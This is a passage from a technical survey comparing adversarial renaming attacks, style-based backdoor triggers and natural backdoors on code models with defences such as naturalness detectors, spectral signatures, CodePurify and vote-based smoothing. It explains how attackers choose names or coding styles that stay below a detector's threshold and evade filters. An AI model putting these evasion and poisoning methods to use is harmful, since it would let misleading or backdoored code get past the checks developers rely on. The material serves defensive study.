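On a deployed model, a second test could examine only the programs that the first one flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. In the example with 100 attacks, about 83 true and 303 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 1.5% to 21%. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a rare, legitimate name could easily make a clean program fail both.

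### What a false alarm costs

At a precision of 1.5%, the detector raises 66 false alarms for every attack it catches. Responding to every alarm makes sense only if stopping one attack is worth more than 66 unnecessary responses.

Refusing the program is drastic, since 6,064 clean submissions would get no answer. The usual tests can hide this problem. Yan and colleagues measured how well their model, COOD+, found the right code for a query, on a scale up to 100. On Python, it scored 70.24 when the researchers removed the odd inputs and 73.10 when the detector removed them. They think the detector probably also removed clean inputs of lower quality. If so, the average rose because the model did not have to answer some of the harder queries, and the people who sent those queries would have received nothing.

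Having a person review flagged programs keeps the model's answer but takes time. At an assumed five minutes each, the 6,156 alarms would take 513 hours to review, or more than five and a half hours per attack found. Reviewers who see dozens of false alarms for each real one may also stop paying attention, a problem known in hospitals and other places that use alarms as alarm fatigue. Alon and Kamfonas cite advice to keep false alarm rates low for this reason.

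Masking one name does much less harm. With the distance detector at its chosen $\sigma$, it lowered code2vec's F1 on clean methods by about two points. Rewriting can preserve more information than masking, but it may also change a correct answer, and the defender has to run the purifier. If the service returns code to the user, the unwanted new names may end up in a real program.

Dropping a clean training sample often does even less harm, because the model has thousands of others. KillBadCode removed 8.30% of clean samples, according to its abstract, with little loss of accuracy. But a filter that removes unusual vocabulary will tend to remove code from specialised fields and code with names in languages other than English, so the model may get worse at that code while its average score barely changes.

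The published false alarm rates for code detectors come from benchmarks, and none appears to come from a service that developers use every day. The operator of such a service could estimate the false alarm rate without knowing which programs are attacks, by running the detector silently and measuring the share of programs it flags. In the example with 100,000 programs, the detector would flag 6.16%, almost the same as the true false alarm rate of 6.07%, because nearly all the programs are clean.

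## What happens when the attacker chooses natural names?

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets an attacker use less natural names without being detected. Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade a detector, so they don't measure how well a detector works against an attacker who tries to stay below its threshold.

### The attacker's problem with a detector in place

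Let $f$ be the victim model, $y$ the correct answer for a snippet $c$, and $E(c)$ the set of programs that behave like $c$. The detector gives each program a score $S$, with higher scores for less natural code, and flags those above a threshold $\tau$. The attacker needs a program $c'$ that meets three conditions:

$$c' \in E(c), \qquad f(c') \neq y, \qquad S(c') \le \tau$$

Without the detector, only the first two apply. Let $W(c)$ be the set of programs that satisfy those two, the working changes. The detector fully protects $c$ only if even the most natural working change scores above the threshold:

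$$\min_{c' \in W(c)} S(c') > \tau$$

Suppose that five new names for a variable would mislead the model, that they score 14, 12, 11, 9 and 6, and that the detector flags scores above 10. An attack that picks the most damaging name might return the one that scores 14, which would count as a detection in an experiment. An attacker who also checks the score would use the name that scores 6, so the snippet is still vulnerable even though the detector rules out three of the five names.

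If a snippet has $k$ working changes and the detector independently flags each with probability $d$, at least one goes undetected with probability $1 - d^k$. The table uses $d = 0.92$, roughly the share of ALERT's clone-detection examples that GPT-4 scored at 2 or below.

| Working changes the attacker can find | Chance that at least one goes unflagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |
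| 30 | 92% |

The changes to one snippet are not independent, because a function that makes one new name look odd may do the same to others, so the real chances are probably lower. The attacker also has to compute the score, estimate it with a similar language model, or learn from the service's responses which inputs it flags.

In a poisoning attack, the third condition applies to the whole training set. To evade KillBadCode, for example, the attacker needs a trigger that the model learns but that is not among the ten tokens with the highest totals.

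### ALERT and names that fit the context

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, present ALERT as the first attack on code models to require naturalness. They aimed to satisfy human reviewers, who may reject code with bad names, rather than to evade automatic detectors. In one example, a short C function called `buffer_empty` has a parameter named `buffer`. The older attack MHM renamed the parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT renamed it to `queue`. Both names misled the victim model.

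To rename a variable, ALERT splits the original name into pieces and uses a pre-trained model such as CodeBERT to generate replacements for each piece that fit the surrounding code. It then compares the vectors of the new and original names in context, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the experiments, ALERT generated 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable and kept the 30 most similar. It then used only the victim model's outputs to search for a combination of these names that changed the model's answer.

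This procedure only loosely limits how unnatural a name can be. ALERT keeps the 30 best candidates even if none is very good. It also pools candidates from all of a variable's occurrences, so a name that suits one line may fit badly in another. Because the model predicts the pieces of a name separately, they may not form a sensible whole.

Yang and colleagues compared the attack success rates of ALERT and a version of MHM that chose from the same natural names but searched by random sampling.

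| Task | CodeBERT: MHM with natural names | CodeBERT: ALERT | GraphCodeBERT: MHM with natural names | GraphCodeBERT: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 53.62% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | 20.05% | 27.79% | 3.42% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 35.78% | 32.11% | 61.47% |

Both attacks used natural names, so the table shows how much a better search helps. To measure how much the restriction to natural names weakens an attack, Yang and colleagues would also have had to run ALERT's search with unrestricted names. The authorship figures also come from a test set of only 132 files.

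### Why people rated the names higher than GPT-4 did

Four programmers rated the new names in 100 C snippets. They saw each altered snippet beside the original, with the changed variables highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT averaged 3.95. The paper gives the original MHM's average as 1.86 in the results section but 2.18 in the introduction. MHM with ALERT's candidate names scored only slightly below ALERT, so the choice of candidate names accounts for most of the improvement.

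*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) also reports a user study. Examples from ALERT and from the paper's own attack, CODA, both averaged about 4.5, while those from CARROT, which can insert dead code as well as rename identifiers, averaged 2.94. But when GPT-4 later scored ALERT's examples for *Evaluate-and-Purify*, they averaged 1.94.

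GPT-4 may judge more harshly than people do, but other differences probably also contribute to the low scores. The programmers in that study largely agreed with a judge trained on GPT-4's scores, so they probably gave low scores too.

One difference is that GPT-4 had to consider whether an experienced programmer might have chosen the name. The name `queue` may be natural and keep much of the meaning of `buffer`, but an experienced programmer would be unlikely to choose it for a parameter of type `Buffer` in a function called `buffer_empty`. GPT-4's prompt also described the altered code as adversarial, whereas Yang and colleagues didn't tell their raters which attack had produced each example.

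The studies also differed in what the raters were comparing. The four programmers rated ALERT's names alongside MHM's random ones, and `queue` looks very reasonable after `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. CARROT's inserted code may have similarly affected the ratings in the CODA study.

The choice of snippets probably helped ALERT too. Yang and colleagues used only snippets of at most 200 tokens on which ALERT and both versions of MHM had succeeded. These were presumably easy to attack, and ALERT stops as soon as it succeeds, so it may have needed to rename only one or two variables in each. GPT-4 scored a much larger collection that included harder cases.

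An attacker therefore can't infer from high human ratings whether ALERT's names will pass a particular detector. A detector that agreed with the four programmers would let most of the names through, while one that agreed with GPT-4 would flag most of them. A detector based on perplexity, which barely correlates with human ratings, could produce a different result from either.

### Changing structure as well as names

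CODA takes its changes from real programs. It finds training examples that the victim model assigns to its second most likely answer for the attacked program, then makes that program more like them without changing its behaviour. In one example, CodeBERT correctly recognised a sorting function with 96.52% confidence. CODA replaced the function's `for` loops with `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, names taken from a function that checks for palindromes. CodeBERT then classified the sorting function as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence.

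A naturalness detector would have little evidence of an attack here, because `t`, `len` and `while` are common in ordinary C code. ALERT and CARROT both failed to mislead CodeBERT on this function. Across 15 combinations of model and task, CODA found 72.51% more successful adversarial examples than ALERT on average, and took about half as long.

Tian and colleagues assume that rewriting a loop or condition doesn't make code less natural, but the judgments of developers in the study by Le-Cong and colleagues often contradict this.

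*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes STRIKE, an attack from September 2026 that uses a large language model to rewrite one block of code at a time. The rewrites add harmless lines that resemble a developer's temporary checks, replace control structures, or reorder independent statements. If these changes don't mislead the victim model, STRIKE also renames identifiers. The table gives average success rates on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

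| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 36% | 99% | 74% |
| CODA | 25% | 93% | Not applicable |
| ALERT | 18% | 61% | 48% |

Weak victim models probably account for much of the attacks' success on vulnerability detection, since their accuracy on clean code was only 64% to 65%. It is unclear which programs the researchers attacked. They name Juliet, a C test suite, as the source, but the sizes of their training and test sets match those of the FFmpeg and Qemu data that Yang and colleagues used. CodeBERT's accuracy, 63.76%, is also identical in the two papers.

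On clone detection, STRIKE succeeded about twice as often as ALERT without moving further from the original code, at least by the paper's own measure. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered code was 96.80% for STRIKE and 96.45% for ALERT. This measure covers the whole snippet, so one strange name may hardly affect it.

STRIKE's threat model requires the altered code to remain natural in context, but does not limit the score a detector may give it. Tian and colleagues' formal definition for CODA requires the altered code to be valid, behave the same as the original, and cause a wrong prediction, with naturalness as a further aim.

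### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker may not need to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues trained models on clean data and then searched for names that pushed many different inputs towards a chosen answer. They call these weaknesses natural backdoors because they arise in ordinary training. The trigger names can still look very odd. For instance, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify a defective function as safe.

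Some adversarial names look normal. In a code search for "Read credentials from file", one result contained a hard-coded secret key. Renaming `path` to `filename` in that snippet moved it from sixth place to second. `filename` appears in 3.66% of the Python training samples, so there is no reason for an attacker or a detector to treat it as unusual.

The researchers then tested several defences. The first three columns of figures show how often the triggers succeeded on defect detection. The last column shows the average position of the attacker's snippet in the search results, so a higher number means a weaker attack.

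| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | Average position in code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% | 27.3% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% | 33.7% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% | 36.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 48.7% |

KillBadCode barely reduced the average attack success rate on defect detection, from 37.4% to 36.8%. This is expected because there were no poisoned samples to remove. DeCE, which changes training to stop a model from relying too heavily on triggers, did no better.

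CodePurify checks inputs to a deployed model, using an entropy-based score to locate suspicious code and a language model to replace it. It more than halved the attack success rate on CodeBERT and UniXcoder, but more than a quarter of the attacks on UniXcoder still worked. It may also find long, strange triggers more easily than a name like `filename`.

Unlearning had the best overall results, but it trains the model to ignore triggers that the defender has already found. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger their search missed could still work. They also tested every defence with triggers found on the undefended models, so an attacker who searched again on a defended model might do better.

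The researchers traced part of the problem to words that occur unusually often with one answer in the training data. For example, the attacker's snippet appeared on average 30.99% of the way down the search results with the five-part trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, and 40.86% of the way down without `filename`. But the most strongly associated words did only slightly better than random words when used alone as triggers. In these tests, the strongest attacks needed an unusual combination of words, which gives a detector some chance of finding them.

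### Backdoors made from coding style

Ye and colleagues avoid odd names by using an uncommon coding style as the trigger. One of their triggers is a `for` loop with an empty header and with its condition and increment in the body.

The next table compares these triggers with three kinds of inserted trigger. The success rates are averages over four tasks with CodeBERT. The detection rates are averages over four defences, with 10% of the data poisoned.

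| Trigger | Success, 1% poisoned | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 10% poisoned | Detected, CodeT5 | Detected, StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 52.1% | 62.0% |
| `rb` in names | 92.1% | 97.9% | 99.3% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 93.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 66.3% | 58.4% |
| Coding style | 85.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 18.4% | 21.1% |

Switching from dead-code triggers to coding-style triggers lowers the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points when 5% of the training data is poisoned, and by almost 13 points when 1% is poisoned. But the defences miss about four in five of the style-based samples. On StarCoder, one defence, BadActs, caught only 2.40% of these samples while flagging 4.68% of clean ones.

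All four defences look for unusual activity inside the model, so the study doesn't show how a naturalness detector would perform. KillBadCode would do little against a trigger such as `i = i + 1`, because removing all samples that contain `=` would leave almost no training data. A detector that counted whole constructions instead of tokens might do better, but it would also flag code by programmers who prefer the rarer style.

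People also had trouble spotting the style triggers. Ye and colleagues had two groups of ten participants look for poisoned samples and counted a sample as found if most of the group marked it. The groups found 42% and 50% of the samples with style triggers, compared with 92% and 100% of those with dead code. These percentages come from very few samples. The paper gives the poisoned share as both 25% and 10 out of 50, which is 20%, and the results are consistent with 12 poisoned samples per trigger.

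Rewriting the training data in a uniform style can remove such a trigger, but the defender has to choose the right style. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack using the empty-header loop succeeded 89% of the time. Rewriting all `for` loops in a third form reduced this to 7%, but turning them into `while` loops left it at 89%, and converting them to the trigger's own form raised it to 99%. Large language models that rewrote the code in a standard style disrupted nearly all of the inserted triggers, but an average of only 63% of the style triggers.

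### What naturalness costs the attacker

Let $A(\tau)$ be the attack success rate when the attacker may only use programs that score $\tau$ or less, and let $A(\infty)$ be the rate with no limit. The cost of naturalness is then

$$A(\infty) - A(\tau)$$

To measure the limit's effect, researchers would have to run the same attack with and without it, on the same snippets and with the same number of tries. None of these attack studies did this, so the evidence is indirect.

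Restricting attackers to natural names may make renaming attacks only slightly less successful. In *NameTrap*, chosen names misled AI coding agents far more often than random ones did. An attacker evidently doesn't need random strings, although a detector might still flag the chosen names. The success rates of ALERT, CODA and STRIKE also show that an attack's success depends heavily on its search method. When an attack limited to natural names fails, a better search might still find a name that works, so published success rates tend to understate what an attacker could achieve.

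How much effectiveness an attacker loses by making a backdoor look natural depends more on how much data they can poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, the single change from `i++` to `i = i + 1` worked only about 10% of the time in one experiment by Ye and colleagues. Combining it with a rare loop form raised the success rate to between 56% and 79%, but also made the code more distinctive. These figures are rough, since success rates for the empty-header loop range from 59% to 86% in the paper's tables at the same poisoning rate, apparently with the same model and data.

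No published attack appears to use the score from the distance detector, ONION or EP-Shield's judge as a limit during its search. The closest thing to a direct attack on a detector is a pair of adaptive tests that KillBadCode's developers ran, but neither test targeted the total that KillBadCode ranks.

Such an attack on an LLM judge might not require a new method. Many of Beam-Attack's summarisation examples scored above the suggested threshold, even though Beam-Attack does not optimise for a judge's score. An attacker with access to the judge could run several existing attacks on the same snippet and submit the successful version that scored highest.

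## How do naturalness detectors compare with other defences?

Most naturalness detectors examine only the code, without using the victim model. Some competing defences examine the model's response to the code, and others change the model or its input to make attacks less effective.

### Traces in the model's internal vectors

A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger, so poisoned samples may share a feature in the vectors that the model computes for them. Spectral signatures, a defence from image recognition, looks for that feature in a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects a vector $R(x_j)$ for each sample. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most around their average $\bar{R}$. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

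$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. Studies of code models usually use the top ten directions instead of one.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that the usual settings for spectral signature were poor, so they tried 28 combinations of the number of directions, the model that supplied the vectors and the share of data removed. Without a defence, all nine attacks on a model that summarised Python functions succeeded every time. With 1% of the data poisoned, the usual settings and the best ones both stopped every attack. The table gives attack success rates after filtering when more of the data was poisoned.

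| Trigger | 5% poisoned, usual settings | 5% poisoned, best settings | 10% poisoned, usual settings | 10% poisoned, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 98.25% | 28.07% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 100% | 4.29% | 100% | 99.02% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 0% | 0% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

To find the best settings, the researchers retrained the victim model after each filtering and attacked it with the known trigger. A defender can't do this because they don't know the trigger. To avoid the retraining, the researchers also suggest comparing settings by the share of clean samples in the remaining data. This share tracked the success of the defence much better than the detection rate did (rank correlation of 0.76 versus 0.31), but computing it also requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

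The results on the number of directions are more useful to a defender. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate after removal averaged 10.8% in settings with ten or more directions and 97.8% in those with three or fewer. At the higher poisoning rates, both groups averaged above 75%. But removing 10% of a set in which 1% is poisoned discards at least 9% of the clean samples, although the quality of the summaries barely changed.

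These results are the opposite of those in the study that introduced AFRAIDOOR, where spectral signatures stopped most dead-code attacks but few AFRAIDOOR attacks. Both studies tested attacks on code summarisation in Python, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

Sample length may affect detection here too. With CodeBERT's vectors and 1% of the data poisoned, the AFRAIDOOR samples the filter missed averaged 114 tokens, and those it caught averaged 92. With CodeT5's vectors, however, the missed samples were shorter than the caught ones.

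A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, was harder to protect. With 1% of the data poisoned, Le and colleagues used 50 directions instead of ten, which reduced AFRAIDOOR's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and that of the grammar's triggers from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All these success rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have contained as few as eight triggered functions.

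Activation clustering, which sorts vectors into two groups by similarity and treats one group as poisoned, also needs a model trained on the suspect data. Neither method can protect a deployed model against an attack that renames a variable in its input without changing the training data.

### Hiding part of the code and watching the answer

If one line controls the model's answer, hiding that line should change the answer. OSeqL uses this to check individual snippets sent to a deployed model. It makes copies of the snippet with different parts hidden and looks for a copy whose prediction stands out from the rest.

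Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, apply the idea to names as well as statements. (This is a different team from the one behind EP-Shield.) CodePurify hides each name everywhere it occurs, then each statement apart from its keywords, and runs the victim model on every version. The suspicion score $I_i$ of a part is the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. In a poisoned snippet, only the trigger should have a high score, whereas in a clean one many parts should matter a little. CodePurify measures this with entropy:

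$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

If $H$ is below a threshold, CodePurify hides the part with the highest score and uses CodeBERT to fill the gap. The defender can set the threshold using only clean code.

The experiments can't have used exactly this formula. Changes in confidence lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the $P_i$ close to equal. If a snippet has ten parts, and hiding the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68 while hiding any other part changes it by 0.02, the snippet's entropy is 2.28 with natural logarithms. The entropy of a clean snippet with nine parts can't exceed 2.20, so a threshold would mostly separate short snippets from long ones. The paper suggests a default threshold of 0.1, but the entropy of a snippet with two or more parts can't fall below 0.58. The software presumably rescales the scores or the entropy.

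The CodePurify paper compares CodePurify with four older defences. It uses three dead-code triggers and one renaming trigger, each with 1% and 5% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the average attack success rate. OSeqL doesn't work on code repair because it needs a model that picks a label.

| Task and model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
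|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.92% | 65.48% | 69.37% | 74.45% | 63.84% | 44.24% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.10% | 69.41% | 84.59% | 64.21% | 74.82% | 4.32% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 90.99% | 96.66% | 57.28% | 17.98% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 80.74% | 95.55% | 57.34% | 16.86% |
| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.53% | 74.89% | 14.60% | 47.62% | – | 2.39% |
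| Code repair, CodeT5 | 98.97% | 72.96% | 14.68% | 59.70% | – | 2.56% |

CodePurify had the lowest average attack success rate in all six rows. OSeqL was effective against some dead-code attacks but almost useless against renaming. On clone detection with CodeBERT, dead-code attacks still succeeded between 10% and 74% of the time under OSeqL, and renaming attacks at least 97% of the time. Activation clustering tended to succeed or fail completely. On code repair with CodeBERT, it reduced the success rate of six of the eight attacks to below 2%, but one still worked 98% of the time.

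The result for CodeT5 on defect detection looks too good. After purification, the model recognised about 96% of the triggered functions as defective, although it judges only about 60% of clean functions correctly. It may be strongly biased towards labelling functions as defective, or the hidden parts may cause that bias.

ONION, the only naturalness detector in this comparison, stopped fewer attacks than CodePurify in all six rows and reduced performance on clean code more in five of them. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by one to five points. On code repair, CodeBERT's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct program on a scale up to 100, fell from 83 to 48. ONION deletes some of the program's tokens, which makes it hard for a model to repair the program properly. CodePurify's replacements lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on any task, compared with up to eight points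 for OSeqL and up to five for activation clustering.

CodePurify detects triggers by their influence on the model's output, so making a trigger natural doesn't hide it. An attacker might still evade CodePurify by spreading the trigger across the snippet, because CodePurify replaces only one part of each snippet. AFRAIDOOR spreads its triggers out, but Mu and colleagues did not test CodePurify against it.

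### A classifier trained on attacked code

Ghannoum and Ghafari trained CodeGarrison, a 2025 classifier, on vectors of clean and poisoned code. The "poisoned" samples come from tools that generate adversarial examples, including ALERT and MHM, so the experiment tests whether the classifier recognises altered code, not whether it finds a backdoor trigger.

Its precision and recall on the test set imply a false alarm rate of about 6%, but the counts of right and wrong answers elsewhere in the paper give 3.8%. Both sets of figures give a detection rate of 92–93%.

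The researchers then left one attack out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy remained between 92% and 95% for ALERT, MHM and the attack by Yefet and colleagues. It fell to 60.9% (68.6% elsewhere in the paper) for CodeFooler, which the researchers adapted from an attack on ordinary text. CodeFooler's samples have almost the same vectors as clean code, but the paper describes the names in them as more suspicious to human readers and says some are very long or meaningless. A naturalness detector might catch these samples.

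The paper's comparison with ONION does not show which approach is better, because the reported results conflict. ONION's accuracy is 89–91% in the results table, only slightly below CodeGarrison's, but 42–54% in the text for the same attacks.

### Adversarial training

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of adversarial training on CodeBERT. RoPGen trains on code rewritten in different styles. SPACE alters the vectors that represent the code, searching for the small change that most reduces the model's performance. The paper also tests its own system, ENBECOME, which leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote over its predictions on randomly edited copies of each input. The success rates are averages over three attacks, MHM, ALERT and CODA.

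| Defence | Defect detection: attack success | Defect detection: clean accuracy | Clone detection: attack success | Clone detection: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.43% | 61.86% | 21.51% | 96.72% |
| RoPGen | 21.77% | 63.40% | 5.54% | 97.30% |
| SPACE | 27.29% | 64.23% | 12.47% | 97.05% |
| ENBECOME, 100 copies | 9.74% | 62.15% | 1.33% | 96.72% |

The paper gives RoPGen's average on clone detection as 3.52%, but its results for the three attacks average 5.54%. The abstract also says ENBECOME reduced accuracy on defect detection by 0.29 points, but the results show that it rose by the same amount.

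Both kinds of adversarial training improved accuracy on clean code, whereas in experiments by Yefet and colleagues, adversarial training lowered code2vec's F1 on clean code by about five points. The extra training examples may simply have helped a model that got only 62% of clean functions right.

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* uses a harder test, in which the attacker adapts to the defence. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on attacked code, then optimises new attacks against the fine-tuned model. Each attack inserts a misleading string where it doesn't affect how the program runs.

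| Where the string goes | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| A disabled preprocessor block | 99.03% | 0% |
| The name of an unused macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead code | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| A variable's name | 43.49% | 89.56% |

Fine-tuning stopped the attacks that used comments and disabled blocks but made renaming twice as effective. Only 3.88% of the model's correct detections withstood all five attacks, up from 0.13% before fine-tuning. On clean code, the model detected 24.72% of vulnerable functions, down from 31.04%.

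### Changing every input

Uniform renaming replaces names with placeholders such as `var1` and `var2`. This makes simple renaming attacks impossible, because the original and renamed programs give the model the same input. It works like hiding the variable names, which lowered code2vec's F1 by about ten points even after retraining. Names from outside libraries have to stay, so an attacker who can choose which library function to call still has some influence. Dead code can also get through, because an unused variable declared on the first line becomes `var1` and shifts every later number by one.

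Stripping comments and preprocessor directives, the C instructions that are processed before the rest of the program is compiled, gives the same kind of protection. In the LLM study, it reduced the success of attacks hidden in comments, disabled blocks and macro names to zero, but it didn't stop attacks through variable names and dead code. It also had a large effect on clean code, because 57% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained directives. On vulnerable functions that had not been attacked, stripping raised Llama's detections from 1,552 to 1,685. This means that the model had been basing some of its decisions on comments, and without them it may also report more vulnerabilities that don't exist.

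Other methods change only the inputs that look likely to mislead the model. The input-denoising method from 2023, which singled out `a1_selection` in the earlier example, replaces one misleading name. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) propose a broader system in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*. It first estimates how reliable the model's answer is. If the estimate is low, it searches for an equivalent version of the program, or a small shift in the program's vector, that makes the answer look more reliable.

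The preliminary results for rewriting the code and shifting the vector concern ordinary mistakes in vulnerability detection, not attacks. Rewriting raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.36% to 71.52%, and shifting the vector raised it to 76.75%. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy rose from 62.99% to 65.26% with rewriting and to 68.32% with shifting. Rewriting took 50 to 59 seconds per input, and shifting the vector took two to three.

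The first stage is a weak point. On code generation, perplexity predicted which answers were wrong with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.56 to 0.67, and measures of confidence did no better on vulnerability detection. An attack can make detection harder still by producing a wrong answer with high confidence. In the sorting example, code2vec gave its wrong answer with almost complete confidence, so a test based on confidence would have accepted the answer without adapting the input.

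### Voting over edited copies

ENBECOME adapts randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition, to code. It makes 100 copies of each input and inserts, deletes or replaces random characters in about 90% of the names in each copy, changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The victim model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME outputs the most common answer.

Taking a vote over copies of a program with slightly altered identifiers works if small changes to the attacker's chosen name stop it from misleading the model. For example, if `mp3` misleads the model but `mQ3` and `mp` don't, the attack fails on most of the copies and the vote restores the correct answer. Voting also helped against CODA, which changes a program's structure but also renames identifiers.

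With 10,000 copies instead of 100, the attack success rate on defect detection was still about 9%. The attacks that still succeeded must therefore have used names that misled the model even after most of the random edits. An attacker could search for such names deliberately, but Han and colleagues report no attack that does this.

On other models, the vote reduced ALERT's success rate from 79.11% to 25.46% for GraphCodeBERT and from 77.88% to 13.32% for CodeT5. It also worked on StarCoder and CodeLlama, but their accuracy on clean code was only 50% and 48% in a task with two possible answers, so there was little correct behaviour to protect. The vote also reduced the success rate of a backdoor that uses tokens in names, from over 96% to 9.30% on clone detection and from 91.55% to 42.31% on defect detection.

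The LLM study tested a smaller vote, using five copies of the code with at most two identifiers renamed in each, and it helped little. Against attacks using names optimised on the victim model, it lowered the success rate from 43.49% to 34.57% for Llama, from 85.41% to 82.71% for CodeAstra, and from 16.27% to 14.63% for StarCoder2. The study concludes that optimised names withstand small random changes, but most of the copies probably still contained the attacker's name. In a function with seven names, renaming two at random replaces the attacker's name in at least three of the five copies only about 14% of the time. ENBECOME edits the attacker's name in about nine copies out of ten. The study's discussion of this defence gives no figure for its effect on clean code.

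Voting avoids retraining but makes every answer slower. On defect detection, ENBECOME needed 0.72 seconds per input, compared with 0.01 for a model trained with RoPGen. The paper counts the 1,328 seconds spent making copies of the 1,000 test samples as preparation, but a service would have to make copies of every new input, for a total of about two seconds each. RoPGen took 39 hours to train and SPACE took 37 minutes. On these figures, voting uses more total computing time than SPACE after about 1,100 inputs and more than RoPGen after about 69,000.

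### What the certificate covers

Han and colleagues also calculate how many names an attacker can change without altering the vote, a number called the certified radius. Suppose that a snippet has $h$ names, and that each copy keeps $k$ of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest completely. The attacker has changed $r$ names. If a copy masks all of those, it is identical to a copy of the original program, and the model has to give the same answer. The attack can therefore affect only the other copies, whose share is

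$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

Let $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ be lower and upper bounds on the share of copies that receive the correct answer. The paper certifies $r$ changes if

$$\underline{p} - \beta\,\overline{p} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With ten names and one kept in each copy, $\beta$ is $r/10$. If all 100 copies receive the correct answer, the lower bound is about 93% at 99.9% confidence, and the upper bound is practically 100%. With four changed names, the correct answer keeps at least 53% of the vote, which is a majority. With five, the guaranteed share falls to 43%, so the certified radius is 4. Multiplying $\beta$ by $\overline{p}$ assumes that the model's answer doesn't depend on which names a copy keeps. Using $\beta$ alone is safer and makes almost no difference when the vote is this clear.

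If each copy keeps at least one name, the method cannot certify changes to half or more of the names, however many copies it uses. If the copies keep no names, $\beta$ is zero and the guarantee covers every possible renaming, but the method is then the same as uniform renaming and has the same loss of accuracy.

On defect detection, the average radius was 1.63 names out of 6.55, although another table in the paper gives 1.85 for the same model and task. On clone detection, it was 2.39 out of 8.20. An attacker who can rename every variable can exceed both limits.

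More seriously, the proof describes a different system from the one in the experiments. The proof requires the altered names to disappear from a copy, but ENBECOME only edits some of their characters. If an attacker renames `buffer` to `queue`, the edited copies of the original and renamed programs might contain `bufer` and `quDue`. The model may treat these differently, in which case the argument fails. Unless the edits remove every trace of a name, the published radii are not guarantees for the system that Han and colleagues tested. A version that masks the names would fit the proof much better, but it might be less accurate on clean code.

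Even a correct certificate of this kind would cover only renaming, because dead code and reordered statements change parts of the program that every copy keeps. It also would not cover programs on which the vote is wrong before any attack. A deployed service receives only the altered snippet, so it can't check whether the attacker has stayed within the radius.

### Adding a detector to a hardened model

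The results on Llama suggest that a naturalness detector could complement adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable to changes in variable names, which were then the attacker's best route. According to the LLM study, its optimised names often look unnatural, and a style checker or a project's naming rules might flag them. A naturalness detector could therefore catch them too, but the researchers didn't screen the names to test this.

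Adversarial training should, in theory, make attacks easier to detect if it removes some of the changes that would mislead the model and adds no new ones, because the most natural change that remains can be no more natural than before. For Llama, however, the success rate of renaming rose from 43% to 90%, which suggests that training did add new ones. It is unknown whether the new names were more natural than the old ones.

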